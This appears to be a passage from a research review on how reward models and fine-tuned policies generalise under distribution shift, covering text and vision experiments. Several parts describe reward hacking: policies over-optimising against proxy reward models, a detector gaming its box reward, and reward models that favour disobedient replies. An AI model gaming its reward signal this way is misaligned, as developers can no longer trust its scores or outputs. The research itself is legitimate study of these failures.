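In the experiments so far, the training and test questions came from the same data set. In the transfer experiment, reward models built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of the three data sets, selected among solutions by a Qwen2.5-7B SFT policy. All 18 combinations of reward model and test set improved on a random choice. The policy was new to the reward model in every combination, and the subject was also new in 12 of them. The gains under domain shift reached 12.1 points for the Llama reward models and 13.0 for the Qwen ones.

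Those two largest gains came from reward models trained on medicine and judging arithmetic. They equaled the gains from reward models trained on arithmetic. A reward model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from medical cases, so it probably relied on something common to both subjects. It may have drawn on mathematical knowledge in the underlying language model, or it may have learned to reject incoherent or incomplete solutions. The second ability would also transfer well, but it would help little with a fluent solution that has one wrong step. A test set in which every wrong solution is complete and well written would help to separate these two explanations.

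The transfer table also doesn't test how well imitation-trained policies transfer to a new subject. The candidates appear to come from policies already trained on the subject being tested, so the subject was new only to the reward model. To compare the two methods, one would train an SFT policy and a reward model on the same medical demonstrations, test both on arithmetic, and measure how much worse each does than a version trained on arithmetic.

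## How text reward models fail under shift

Reward models often stay useful on new inputs, but they are less accurate on them, and some of their apparent robustness comes from ignoring part of the input. Their accuracy can fall much further once a policy trains against their scores, because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.

### New prompts and new answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated prompt shift from response shift by translation. They took one small released reward model that scores English summaries and translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. Averaged over the three languages, the results in per cent were:

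| Source texts | Summaries | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the source texts reduced the reward model's accuracy above chance by about 9%, and translating the summaries reduced it by about 30%. Poor translation may account for some of the second drop, since machine translation can blur the differences between a good summary and a mediocre one.

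Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model that gives its choices an average probability of 80% under the Bradley-Terry formula is right 80% of the time. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original summaries.

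Good calibration far from the training data does not show that a reward model is useful there. A model that gives two pieces of gibberish nearly equal scores has a confidence near 50% and is right about half the time, so it is well calibrated but can't tell which answer is better. Overconfidence close to the training data is the practical problem, because answers there still look normal and a developer has no obvious reason to distrust the scores.

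Prompt shift reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even when the source texts were random words. They conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. Another possible explanation is that this model scored the summaries largely without checking them against the source. Such a model would lose little accuracy under prompt shift, but it would also give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong text.

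### Sixty-nine designed shifts

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to pick the response that follows an instruction better, then tested it across 69 pairs of training and test sets. Some of the shifts were extreme. A reward model trained on Python programming ranked 84% of answers about US history correctly, and one trained on easy pattern puzzles ranked 75% of answers to much harder puzzles correctly.

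Reward models did much worse on other shifts, which were designed to test for particular mistakes. One test set contained instructions such as to name, without using capital letters, an animal that barks, with a remark that a reply in capitals would earn $100. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions gave higher scores to the replies that disobeyed. It also scored accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

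Clymer and colleagues found that trained reward models tended to succeed and fail on the same shifts as a simple baseline with no preference training (r = 0.7 between their accuracies). The baseline uses the original LLaMA and always picks the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The reward models agreed with this baseline on 70% of test pairs but chose the correct response on only 66%.

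How often the reward models repeated the baseline's mistakes was only weakly related to how often the predictable response was the better one in their training data (r = 0.2). This is some evidence against the explanation that they learned to prefer predictable text because it was usually better in training (78% of the time for the extreme shifts). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that were common in the pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, and that happen to correlate with low perplexity, but their evidence is weak. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with the baseline's.

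These results, like those of Hase and colleagues, weaken the case that scorers have a special advantage. Perplexity is calculated from the base model's probabilities of writing a text, so a policy built on LLaMA might transfer from Python to history for the same reason the reward model did. Clymer and colleagues trained no policies, so they did not test this.

They also collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on this benchmark achieved about a twelfth of the possible improvement over the perplexity baseline. They chose these shifts because models failed on them, so the result shows how badly reward models can fail but not how often.

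### Strong reward models with weak labels

If people can't judge a strong model's answers, a developer might train a strong reward model on labels from a weaker one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how well such reward models transfer. They trained a small reward model on half of a preference data set, had it label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They trained a second copy of the larger model on the original labels. They used Llama and Qwen models and six data sets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each test set came from the same category as the training set.

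One of the worst cases was a Llama reward model that trained on HelpSteer3. Its ranking accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test set | 1B, original labels | 8B, labels from the 1B model | 8B, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (held-out pairs) | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.0 |

Le and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as successful on familiar data but fragile elsewhere, though their own breakdown suggests that weak labels account for little of the lost accuracy. On unfamiliar data sets, larger reward models trained on a smaller model's labels were on average 6.4 points less accurate than reward models trained on the test data set's own labels. Training the larger model on the original labels still left a gap of 5.2 points, so the weak labels added only 1.2. The larger model also beat the smaller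 one that had labelled its data in 22 of 24 shifted tests, tied in one, and lost the last by 0.04 points. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), which covered image and text classification as well as preferences, had reported that strong models often end up worse than their weak supervisors under shift.

Failure to generalise doesn't account for all of the remaining 5.2 points either, because the judges' preferences changed along with the data, as they did in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

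Le and colleagues reduced the loss caused by weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 by penalising the larger model when its internal representations moved away from those of the pretrained model. This result fits the idea that fine-tuning on a single preference data set overwrites features that would have transferred.

### Reward models that write their judgments

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output layer. It reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after reasoning. An explicit, or scalar, reward model returns only a number.

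In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained scalar and generative reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the scalar model and the best generative models were about equally accurate, at 73% to 74%. Mahan and colleagues report that the generative models did 10% to 45% better on unfamiliar tasks.

Most of that advantage seems to have existed before any preference training. When prompted to reason and then choose, the original Llama chat model ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly on all of RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, but only 67.8% on UltraFeedback. Preference training improved on this prompted model by 9% to 31% on familiar tasks but by just 2% to 6% on unfamiliar ones. So the generative format probably helps by letting the reward model keep using abilities that the chat model already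 had. It also takes more compute. In the UltraFeedback experiments, each generative result was a majority vote over 32 judgments, while a scalar model needs one pass per answer.

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the written reasoning from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They first trained the model to imitate long judgments by an existing reasoning model, then used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward for matching the recorded preference. On RM-Bench, a test that requires careful reasoning about answers, it had an 8% lead over both a scalar reward model and a generative one that took votes over shorter judgments. They also report that it trained better policies than a scalar reward model did. However, the imitated judgments contain information that preference labels don't, so the reward models being compared didn't have the same training data.

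### Why a policy finds the errors

Training a policy against a reward model unavoidably causes response shift and steers the policy towards bad answers that the reward model overrates. These answers are likely to be unlike those in the reward model's preference data, since training on similar answers would have corrected their scores.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in every thousand is bad and gets its highest score. Its ranking accuracy on randomly chosen pairs is at least 99.8%. But best-of-16 returns one of these overrated answers 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can be even worse, because it can train the policy to produce such answers routinely. Clymer and colleagues likewise warn that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, whereas their tests measure only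 average performance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this over-optimisation develops. Using human judgements would require new labels at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and held out the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy with either best-of-N or PPO and tracked the gold score.

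The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The original policy's score is zero, α sets how fast quality first improves, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the formula translates directly into numbers of candidates. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

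| Candidates (N) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing among four. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-N formula to data with N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results at N = 60,000 well.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers that leave the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score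 but never falls. With half as much variance in the noise as in the gold score, it rises two thirds as fast. Gao and colleagues inferred their explanation from the shape of the curves, since they did not measure how unfamiliar the answers had become.

Larger proxies and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. By their formula, retraining the proxy on fresh answers k times during training would add βd ln k to the final gold score, as one would expect if unfamiliar answers cause the decline. They did not test this.

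The experiment probably understates the problem in practice. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human labels contain errors that a policy can also exploit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall from over-optimisation with direct methods such as DPO, which do not use an explicit reward model. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid a fragile reward model may therefore still have to decide when to stop training.

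### Accurate judges and useful ones

A reward model can thus beat a policy on a fixed test set and still fail once a policy optimises against it. Fixed-set accuracy can even be a poor guide for choosing between two reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined this in creative writing with Qwen3 models. Like the experiment by Gao and colleagues, it used a large judge model in place of people. This judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories. The study trained smaller judges on its labels, then used online DPO to train policies on the smaller judges' preferences.

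Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet the large judge rated the policies produced by the verdict-only judges higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which means winning about two thirds of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the lead clearly exceeded the uncertainty from the sample of matches.

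Under the reasoning judges, policies also lost more quality after their peak (130 points on average, against 60). The largest policy peaked first, after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the next largest. This may be because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't identify the cause.

The clearest example compares one judge at two points in its training. It agreed with the large judge on 79.2% of the fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The two versions had the same size, format and training method, so none of these can explain the difference. In the main comparison, the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges with SFT, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference between them.

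The ranking of the two formats also depends on the large judge, which gave only verdicts and may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The large judge still rated them highly, so the policy may have been over-optimising against the judge that was supposed to detect over-optimisation.

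## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning on visual reasoning tasks

A policy can learn to exploit the errors of a learned reward model, so developers often prefer to check answers with a program. Many visual tasks allow this, because people have already recorded the right number, label or region for each image. The main vision experiments on comparison (c), between reinforcement learning and SFT, therefore use rule-based rewards. In most of them, reinforcement learning did better than ordinary SFT on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers disagree about why, and the results provide only indirect evidence about reward models.

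### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open VLM, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game they designed, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In V-IRL, which uses real street views, the model follows written directions through a city and chooses one action at each point. Each task has a text version, which describes the cards or surroundings in words, and an image version, in which the model has to recognise the cards or landmarks itself.

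For the rule shift, jacks, queens and kings in the card game counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In V-IRL, the model learned to turn by compass direction ("northeast") and was tested on relative directions ("slightly left"). The prompt always stated the current rule. For the visual shift, the model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested on 18 new routes in nine cities around the world.

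During reinforcement learning and in all the tests, a program checked each of the model's answers and added the result to the prompt, and the model could then try again. In GeneralPoints, the model had up to five attempts and needed only one to succeed.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT. One copy continued with SFT on expert answers. The other trained with PPO on the program's reward, which in GeneralPoints ranged from 5 for a correct formula to −3 for an illegal one. The results under shift, in per cent, were:

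| Shift | Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New rule | GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New rule | V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New rule | V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards | GeneralPoints, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | V-IRL, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

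The GeneralPoints figures are the percentages of hands solved. The V-IRL figures for the new rule are the percentages of individual actions that were correct. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of full routes under that rule. The figures for new cities correspond to 3 of the 18 routes at baseline, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after SFT. The fall after SFT is therefore a single route, while the gain from reinforcement learning is much too large to be due to chance.

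Chu and colleagues plot their results on familiar inputs but don't list the exact figures. They call the image version of GeneralPoints an anomaly because SFT failed to keep up with reinforcement learning even without a shift. They tried ten more SFT set-ups, and the success rate did not rise above 30% in any of them. SFT's poor result on red cards is therefore partly a failure to learn the game from images at all.

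### Losses under new rules, gains on new images

Under the new rules, most of the gap between the two methods came from SFT making the model worse. In the text version of GeneralPoints, for example, SFT lowered performance by 8.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.5. Under the visual shifts, most of the gap came from reinforcement learning improving the model, by 17.6 points on red cards and 61.1 in new cities. "SFT memorizes" therefore mainly describes the results under new rules, while "RL generalizes" mainly describes those under visual shifts, and the two results may have different causes.

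SFT's collapse in V-IRL seems to come more from a habit of using the old vocabulary than from losing the ability to work out directions. In one example, the instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and the model answers "northwest" where the new rule requires "right". Chu and colleagues note that this mistake becomes more frequent as SFT continues. Their example routes all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts, so a policy with this habit would fail at the first step however well it understood the scene.

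The card prompts may also have contributed to the losses. In the sample prompts for the new rule, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the output format still gives their value as 10. If this is more than a misprint, a policy that kept counting them as 10 was following one of two contradictory instructions.

When the cards are shown as images, part of the difference comes from perception. More reinforcement learning made the model better at recognising cards and solving hands, while more SFT made it worse at both. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens and neglects the few that name the cards. They describe the better recognition as a by-product of generalisation, but their reward program deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so reinforcement learning also trained recognition directly.

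### A checker that knows the new rule

The checker in this experiment is a program, not a reward model, so the experiment does not show a reward model generalising. The program stays correct under the new rule because the experimenters update it to match. If the hand is a king, 6, 5 and 3, the old rule counts the king as 10, so 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24 is a correct answer. The new rule counts it as 13, which makes that answer wrong and (13 − 5) × (6 − 3) = 24 correct. A reward model trained on the old rule might well keep scoring the first formula highly, but the updated program rejects it.

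The program also helps the policy during the test by reporting which attempts have failed under the new rule. Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text version of GeneralPoints while holding training compute fixed. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rule by only 0.5 points with one attempt, but by 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. So part of the generalisation they measured depends on a checker that is always right about the new task.

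As usual, only reinforcement learning let the policy practise on its own answers and learn from wrong ones. The two methods also differed in two other ways:

- Reinforcement learning included practice at revising failed attempts, and the SFT data contained single answers. This does not seem to explain the gap, at least for text. When Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and verdicts to the SFT data for GeneralPoints, performance under the new rule still declined.
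- Total compute was equal, but reinforcement learning spent much of it on generating attempts. By the formula that Chu and colleagues use, SFT trained on about three times as many tokens in GeneralPoints and 2.7 times as many in V-IRL, which gave it more opportunity to overfit.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nonetheless cites the study in its case for reward models, as part of the academic work that favours on-policy reinforcement learning over offline training for reasoning. Swamy and colleagues extend this evidence to reward models by using "verifier" and "reward model" interchangeably, so that their simple-checker hypothesis covers both. On this view, it makes little difference whether a person wrote the verifier or a network learned it.

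Under distribution shift, it matters a lot whether the checker is known to be correct or is learned. The study supports the claim that training against a correct checker can produce a policy that transfers, but it provides no evidence that a learned checker would remain correct on red cards or under a new rule. The hypothesis that RL transfers because answers are easier to check than to produce also fits only one of the two tasks well. Finding a formula that equals 24 takes some search, while checking one takes a little arithmetic. In V-IRL, the policy picks one of a few actions and the program compares it with the expert's choice, so the difference in difficulty should be small, yet the largest gain came from this task.

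### Replications with Qwen models

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Curr-ReFT*, repeated GeneralPoints with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The percentages of hands solved and of numbers recognised correctly were:

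| Test | Solved, SFT | Solved, RL | Recognised, SFT | Recognised, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 41.5 | 53.6 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| New rule | 24.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| Red cards | 12.7 | 46.4 | 41.3 | 71.3 |
| Both | 9.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning did better again, but the pattern differs from the one in the Llama experiment. Under the new rule, SFT lost 42% of its familiar success rate and reinforcement learning lost 29%, a fairly modest difference. On red cards, they lost 69% and 13%. SFT's recognition also fell sharply on red cards, so much of its failure there was probably perceptual. (The text of the study gives 65.3%, not 71.3%, for reinforcement learning's recognition of red cards, which would still be far ahead of SFT.)

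Deng and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three ordinary visual tasks. The mathematics model learned from geometry and other visual problems, and its unfamiliar test was counting objects. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | Test data | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Familiar | 61.8 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
| Detection | New | 55.3 | 52.3 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 71.3 | 73.5 | 78.8 |
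| Mathematics | New | 40.8 | 30.8 | 74.1 |
| Classification | Familiar | 39.6 | 50.2 | 62.9 |
| Classification | New | 79.3 | 77.2 | 94.7 |

In detection, reinforcement learning led by 13 points on familiar data and 12 on new data, so its advantage there did not come from the shift. The lead grew dramatically only in mathematics. The SFT model may also have been undertrained, because its learning rate was a twentieth of the one used for reinforcement learning. It is also uncertain whether SFT harmed the model on the new counting and detection test sets, because a second table in the same study lists lower scores before training, 17.8% for counting and 22.3% for detection. By those figures, SFT improved both.

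*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. The model was rewarded for the overlap between its box and the correct one, measured as intersection over union, and for following the output format. The training phrases described appearance and position. The out-of-distribution test, LISA-Grounding, requires more reasoning, such as working out which player is the goalkeeper. Over 600 training steps, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.8%.

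This is hard to call memorisation, because the model learned almost nothing from SFT that could fail to transfer. It scored 88.7% on the main familiar test set both before and after training. Reinforcement learning made 5.3 points of its 6.6-point gain on LISA-Grounding in the first 100 steps, when its scores on the familiar tests had hardly moved, so it had probably not become much better at drawing boxes by then. The format reward required the policy to write out its reasoning first, which may have helped with questions that need reasoning.

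Shen and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the reward program. They trained the same model to detect every object matching a list of descriptions and tested it on two other data sets:

| Training | COCO (filtered) | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| RL, standard accuracy measure as reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| RL, same measure with a penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 31.0 |

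Reinforcement learning with the standard measure (mean average precision) as its reward made the model worse than it was before training, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved on the starting model on both unfamiliar data sets. Shen and colleagues treat the decline as reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing what the developer wanted. A program applies its rule in the same way to every new image, but a policy can still exploit a badly chosen rule. When the policy predicts too many boxes, their remedy multiplies the reward by the true number of objects divided by the number of predicted boxes, so ten boxes for two objects earn at most a fifth of the full reward.

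### Training on examples that are too hard

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute much of the difference to the choice of training examples. GRPO gives each sampled answer the value

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times. Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. If two answers are right, GRPO gives each of them a value of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, every value is zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the question. In effect, GRPO skips questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, whereas SFT trains on all of them.

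Lu and colleagues sorted training images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by how many of the model's eight answers to each image were correct. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard images and tested the models on both ordinary photographs and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hard images raised its accuracy on photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.1. Training on medium images raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and 1.4 on artistic renditions.

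They then compared SFT and GRPO on the full training sets with SFT on filtered ones. Average accuracies on four shifted test sets, two for classification and two for locating objects, were:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium examples only | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

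The averages for the starting model come from scores elsewhere in the study, and the last figure corrects a printed average of 62.1, which doesn't match the four scores it averages. GRPO's advantage over ordinary SFT is just under 2 points at both sizes. Most of that gap comes from SFT making the model worse, because GRPO improved on the starting model by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake GRPO. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the ImageNet training set, and including even 5% lowered accuracy on the artistic images by 3.7 points. Hard examples also caused larger changes to the network at each step.

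Filtering doesn't explain all of GRPO's advantage. GRPO still did slightly better than filtered SFT at both model sizes on the LISA data, the harder of the two object-location tests. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3B model, rather than the small set of added weights trained in the main experiments, GRPO scored 50.6% on artistic images, filtered SFT 45.0% and ordinary SFT 35.0%. The classification answers are also single words, so these tests involve little of the multi-step reasoning in the card game.

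A further experiment on visual mathematics comes closer to reasoning. GLM-4.5, a much larger model, wrote worked solutions for SFT, and Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the larger model's solutions | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| SFT on the policy's own correct solutions | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 53.1 |
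| SFT on the larger model's solutions, medium problems only | 50.1 | 55.3 |

The methods in the first and last rows have an advantage over GRPO because their training data contain a stronger model's reasoning. The fairest comparison is with the second row, where the program only discards wrong solutions and the model imitates the rest. This method has no negative feedback, yet it came within about half a point of GRPO at both sizes, so penalising wrong answers made little difference in this experiment.

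Deng and colleagues regard the same feature of GRPO as a defect. A policy that always fails at a task gets no useful signal from it, so they began training with yes-or-no versions of their tasks, then moved to multiple choice and finally to open questions. This raised accuracy on the unfamiliar counting test from 74.1% to 78.4%. Both views can be right, because skipping hard examples protects the model's existing abilities but also prevents it from learning to solve those examples.

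### Other ways of preparing SFT data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of SFT's poor generalisation to fixed prompts. If every training prompt gives the same rule, a policy can learn to ignore the sentence that states it. In the paper's experiments, varying the instructions during training let SFT policies follow new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the training answers helped with harder problems, including arithmetic with five cards and larger grids in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

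Fixed prompts can't fully explain the results of Chu and colleagues, because their reinforcement learning policy also trained under a single rule. That policy may have kept more of the original model's ability to read and follow instructions, in line with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than SFT. When Chu and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a heavily overfitted SFT model, which got under 1% of actions right with the new V-IRL rule, the model failed to recover. This supports the view that their successful policy had kept the ability from the original model, since reinforcement learning seems unable to rebuild it after such overfitting.

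Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the amount and source of the training data in text-only experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of mostly non-mathematical questions. GRPO raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but not on the other questions. However, GRPO had generated eight solutions per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data to match. With about 39,000 correct solutions, SFT came close to GRPO on the unfamiliar questions. It did about as well with 98,000 incorrect solutions added, and better still when 10% of the data came from a larger model.

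The rest of that best data set came from the model that GRPO had already trained. The result therefore shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning. Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among up to ten options would score about 10%, GRPO scored 45.7% and SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. The SFT score is so far below chance that it suggests the test program often failed to find an answer in the policy's output.

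### How much of the claim survives

The claim that SFT memorises by nature is now hard to defend. Chu and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion when adding failed attempts to the data did not help, but later experiments changed the data in other ways and closed most or all of the gap with reinforcement learning. Several of these changes, including removing hard examples and using solutions from a model close to the one in training, bring the target answers nearer to what the policy would already write. Reinforcement learning does this automatically, because the policy writes its own training answers. This is probably the best single explanation for why ordinary SFT damages abilities that reinforcement learning leaves intact, but it is incomplete, since Hou and colleagues got their best results with some data from a more distant model.

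The large gains on new images are harder to explain. In the Llama experiment, reinforcement learning raised the number of successful routes in new cities from 3 to 14, far more than it could have by merely avoiding damage. Lu and colleagues didn't test filtered SFT on GeneralPoints or V-IRL, so their results don't show whether better data would produce similar gains there. This could be tested by running SFT only on the policy's own successful attempts at these tasks in which it also read the cards or landmarks correctly. If that matched PPO, the benefit would come from the checker's selection of examples and not from reinforcement learning as such.

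Neither outcome would show how a learned reward model handles the shift. To test that, the experimenters would have to replace the program with a reward model trained only on black cards, under the rule that face cards count as 10. On red cards, the reward model would only have to read the cards, because the correct formulas would stay the same. Under the new rule, it would also have to detect that the prompt had changed. A learned multimodal reward model would have to get the cards from the image and the rule from the prompt, whereas the environment supplied both to Chu and colleagues' program.

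## Multimodal reward models and the shortcut of ignoring the image

A learned reward model for the card game could rank answers accurately without using the image of the cards. If the wrong answers in its training data tend to be longer or padded with irrelevant detail, it can rank answers by their text alone. Text-only reward models learn similar shortcuts, but a multimodal one can ignore the entire image and still do well on data similar to its training data.

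### How a VLM becomes a reward model

A VLM usually has a vision encoder, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a projection module, which converts those lists into a form that the language model can read along with the text. To turn a VLM into an explicit reward model, developers replace its output layer, just as they do with a text model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did this with InternVL2-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. The new layer returns a score r(v, q, a) for an image v, a question q and an answer a. They froze the vision encoder and trained the rest with the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

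loss = −ln σ(r(v, q, better answer) − r(v, q, worse answer))

Both answers come with the same image, so the image can affect the ranking only if it fits one answer better than the other. Judging this fit is presumably harder to learn than using a feature of the text, such as length, and training puts little pressure on the model to learn it if the text alone is enough to rank the answers.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) defines a judge as failing at visual grounding if it ranks answers better than chance but would give them about the same scores without the images.

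### Training on one data set and testing on the others

Li and colleagues used three sets of preferences between answers to questions about images, including requests for captions. In VLFeedback, the VLM GPT-4V judged answers from several models. The makers of POVID took good answers and inserted false details to create the worse ones. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. All three favour faithful and helpful answers, but the questions, the answers and the method of labelling change from one to the next. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on each and tested it on held-out pairs from all three. The ranking accuracies, in per cent, were:

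| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data, losing about 56% of their advantage over chance. The explicit text reward models of Lin and colleagues lost about 39% in a similar test, though the data sets differ too much for a close comparison. The model trained on POVID ranked every familiar pair correctly but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

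The amount of training data doesn't explain these differences. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two data sets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%, still well above the accuracy with the other training sets.

### A reward model that never sees the image

To test how well reward models could rank responses from text alone, Li and colleagues removed the images from each data set and trained another reward model on the remaining text. On familiar data, these text-only models ranked 85.4% of VLFeedback pairs, 99.5% of POVID pairs and 85.5% of RLHF-V pairs correctly, on average only 1.2 points below the ordinary models. On unfamiliar data, the text-only models did poorly. The ordinary models also relied on the text. When Li and colleagues removed the images only at test time, the ordinary models' accuracy on familiar data fell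 by just 2.8 points on average.

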